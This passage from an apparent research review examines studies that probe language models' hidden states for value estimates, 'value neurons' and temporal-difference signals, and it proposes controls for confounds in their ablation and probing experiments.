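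| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The coordinates clearly matter for solving these problems. But most coordinates in a layer have little effect on their own, so a random 1% is a weak comparison. A later version of the paper adds four stronger ones, built from parts of the network that earlier research identified as unusually large or influential. In layer 2, zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 38.2 points, while the most damaging of the four comparisons lowered it by 9.4. Removing the value neurons left factual recall largely intact.

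A collapse in accuracy is still a strange result of lowering a value estimate. An agent that underestimates its prospects might give up early or keep changing its approach. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, changed how often a model backtracked by editing its activations along a value direction. But a low value estimate should not stop a model from doing arithmetic. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the edit removed something the model needs to work out or write a solution, which may or may not also carry information about value.

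Setting a coordinate to zero also does not set the value estimate to zero. If a coordinate normally lies between -4 and -2 and is higher for questions the model will solve, zero is far outside its normal range, in the direction associated with success.

Xu and colleagues' best evidence against general damage to the network is that the edit spared factual recall, which such damage should also have harmed. But answer length could also explain this result. If the edit adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at every token, a 5-token answer avoids such a mistake 97.5% of the time, while a 300-token solution does so only 22% of the time. Small, general damage would therefore look like a specific loss of reasoning.

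Having the edited model copy out a long passage would help separate the two explanations, since copying takes many tokens but little reasoning. Researchers could also set each coordinate to its average instead of zero, or to its usual value on hard questions. If the coordinates carry an estimate of success, this last edit should make the model act as if an easy question were hard, perhaps by checking its work more often, while leaving its arithmetic intact.

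Xu and colleagues call their intervention results preliminary and name two possible confounds: the stability of the probe across sampled answers and the large activations of some coordinates. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but do not say what it found. Their experiments did not cover models larger than 32 billion parameters or tasks, such as open-ended writing, where a reward is hard to define.

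### Whose reward it is

The search for value neurons started from the relation between a soft-optimal policy's probabilities and its values. As in the corridor, the probabilities determine only advantages, so this relation gives no reason to expect the network to represent a state value.

It gives a better reason to look for the dopamine neurons. The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text, and no reward arrives before the end. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error is therefore the advantage of the chosen token, and the change in value over a paragraph is the sum of its tokens' advantages.

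The experimenters also chose the reward, which was 1 for a correct final answer. Some of the Qwen models had trained on such a reward. Instruction tuning may or may not include one, so similar coordinates in Llama, Phi and Gemma do not by themselves show whether the coordinates depend on training with such a reward. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning is more informative. Xu and colleagues fitted probes to the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and to two models that other groups had made from it by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The base model shared about 44% of its top 1% of coordinates with one trained model and 45% with the other. The two trained models shared about 38% with each other, and random sets would share 1%.

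A substantial share of these coordinates, though less than half, were therefore already in the base model's top 1% before reinforcement learning on correct answers. They may come from learning to predict text, perhaps because it helps to know whether a passage is likely to contain mistakes. The overlap might also arise because probes favour coordinates with unusually large activations, whatever they are trained to predict. Those coordinates probably stay the same during fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's weights. Fitting the same kind of probe to the question's topic and counting the coordinates it shares with the value probe would test this second explanation.

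V^pi is well defined for any policy once someone has specified a reward, whether or not the policy trained on it, so the label Xu and colleagues use for their probe is legitimate. The probe supports the claim that hidden states carry information about the model's chance of answering correctly. The name "reward subsystem" also implies that the coordinates encode an expectation of reward, but these experiments can't separate that from the chance of a correct answer, because every correct answer earned the same reward.

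To separate confidence from value, a researcher could train a model with a reward of 1 for correct geometry answers and 0.5 for correct algebra answers. Correct answers would still be best in both subjects. If the model is equally likely to solve a geometry question and an algebra question, its confidence should be the same for both, but its expectation of reward should be half as large for the algebra question. The test would require the model to learn which subject has the lower reward, and training its policy without a critic would do little to teach it that.

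### Signals of a change in value

In the later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues looked for dopamine neurons by dividing each answer into paragraphs. They sampled completions to estimate how much each paragraph changed the chance of success, then trained a second probe to predict that change. Pruning this probe also left its performance nearly unchanged. In their examples, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

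The average relation is weaker than these examples suggest. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 across layers, counting only paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3. That cut-off gave the highest correlation of the four tried, and a cut-off of 0.1 gave 0.15.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to guide the model's writing. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the probe chose among them. Averaged over three models, this method solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random and 67.3% when the model rated each candidate's likelihood of being correct. The four candidates continue the same text, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the improvement. This is better evidence of value-like information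 than the AUCs at the end of the question, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information without the probe.

One rival method in that experiment scored each candidate by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under its base model. For a soft-optimal policy, that difference is proportional to an advantage. The method solved 63.5% on average, less than choosing at random, so these models' probabilities are a poor guide to advantages in practice.

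In another experiment, Xu and colleagues zeroed 20% of the coordinates in earlier layers, chosen as value neurons. This changed how the layer-5 coordinate varied over an answer, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect on it. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron are connected. But if zeroing 1% of a layer can destroy the model's ability to solve problems, zeroing 20% probably disrupts most of what later layers compute.

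In an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model small reinforcement learning problems, such as finding the way through a grid, and included the rewards received so far in the prompt. They broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation pattern using only a few of many learned features. Some features correlated with the temporal-difference errors of reinforcement learning agents on the same tasks.

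This design avoids two of the problems with maths questions. The model can read the reward in its prompt, so it does not matter whether anyone trained it on that reward, and the rewards can vary while the task stays equally hard. However, the temporal-difference errors used for comparison depend on the learning rule and discount of the agents the researchers chose, much as a neuroscientist's action values depend on the model fitted to an animal's choices. A feature that responds to any surprising reward would also correlate with these errors. Researchers could distinguish it from a feature that tracks temporal-difference error by looking at steps where no reward arrives but expected future reward rises, since the error should be positive there.

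### Other probes for correctness

Several other studies have predicted a model's success from its hidden states. Their labels sound alike but would come apart in some situations.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) probed a reasoning model that often reaches an intermediate answer, checks it and carries on. The probe could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it, and its predictions improved as the answer approached. A readout of V^pi would also improve, because less could still go wrong. But a model that reliably catches its own mistakes has a high V^pi even when its next intermediate answer will be wrong. Examining those cases would help show which quantity the hidden states contain.

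In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a model could ask a teacher a question while solving a problem, and a probe predicted whether the model would eventually succeed before the teacher replied. The best predictions used the hidden states from both before and after the model wrote its question. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, ranged from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to judge without the success rates. If a model succeeds in 85% of single attempts, always predicting 85% gives a Brier score of about 0.128.

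Progress through the answer is another possible correlate, since a model that is nearly finished has fewer chances to make a mistake. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided reasoning into stages and trained linear probes to predict the current stage. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 21.2% on unfamiliar ones, and the signal weakened in longer answers. A linear probe can therefore read progress only weakly from a single hidden state. Differences in progress cannot explain the scores of Xu and colleagues at the end of the question, where every answer is at the same stage, but they could inflate the score of any probe tested on a mixture of early and late positions.

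*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* replaced correctness with a label from an intervention. The experimenters copied a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it now gave the correct answer. It did for 17% of states in a Llama model and 28% in a Qwen model. The label measures whether a state contains something that helps to solve the problem, which a state could do without predicting success, or the reverse. Applying both labels to the coordinates that Xu and colleagues identified would help to show whether zeroing them removes an estimate of success or part of the solution.
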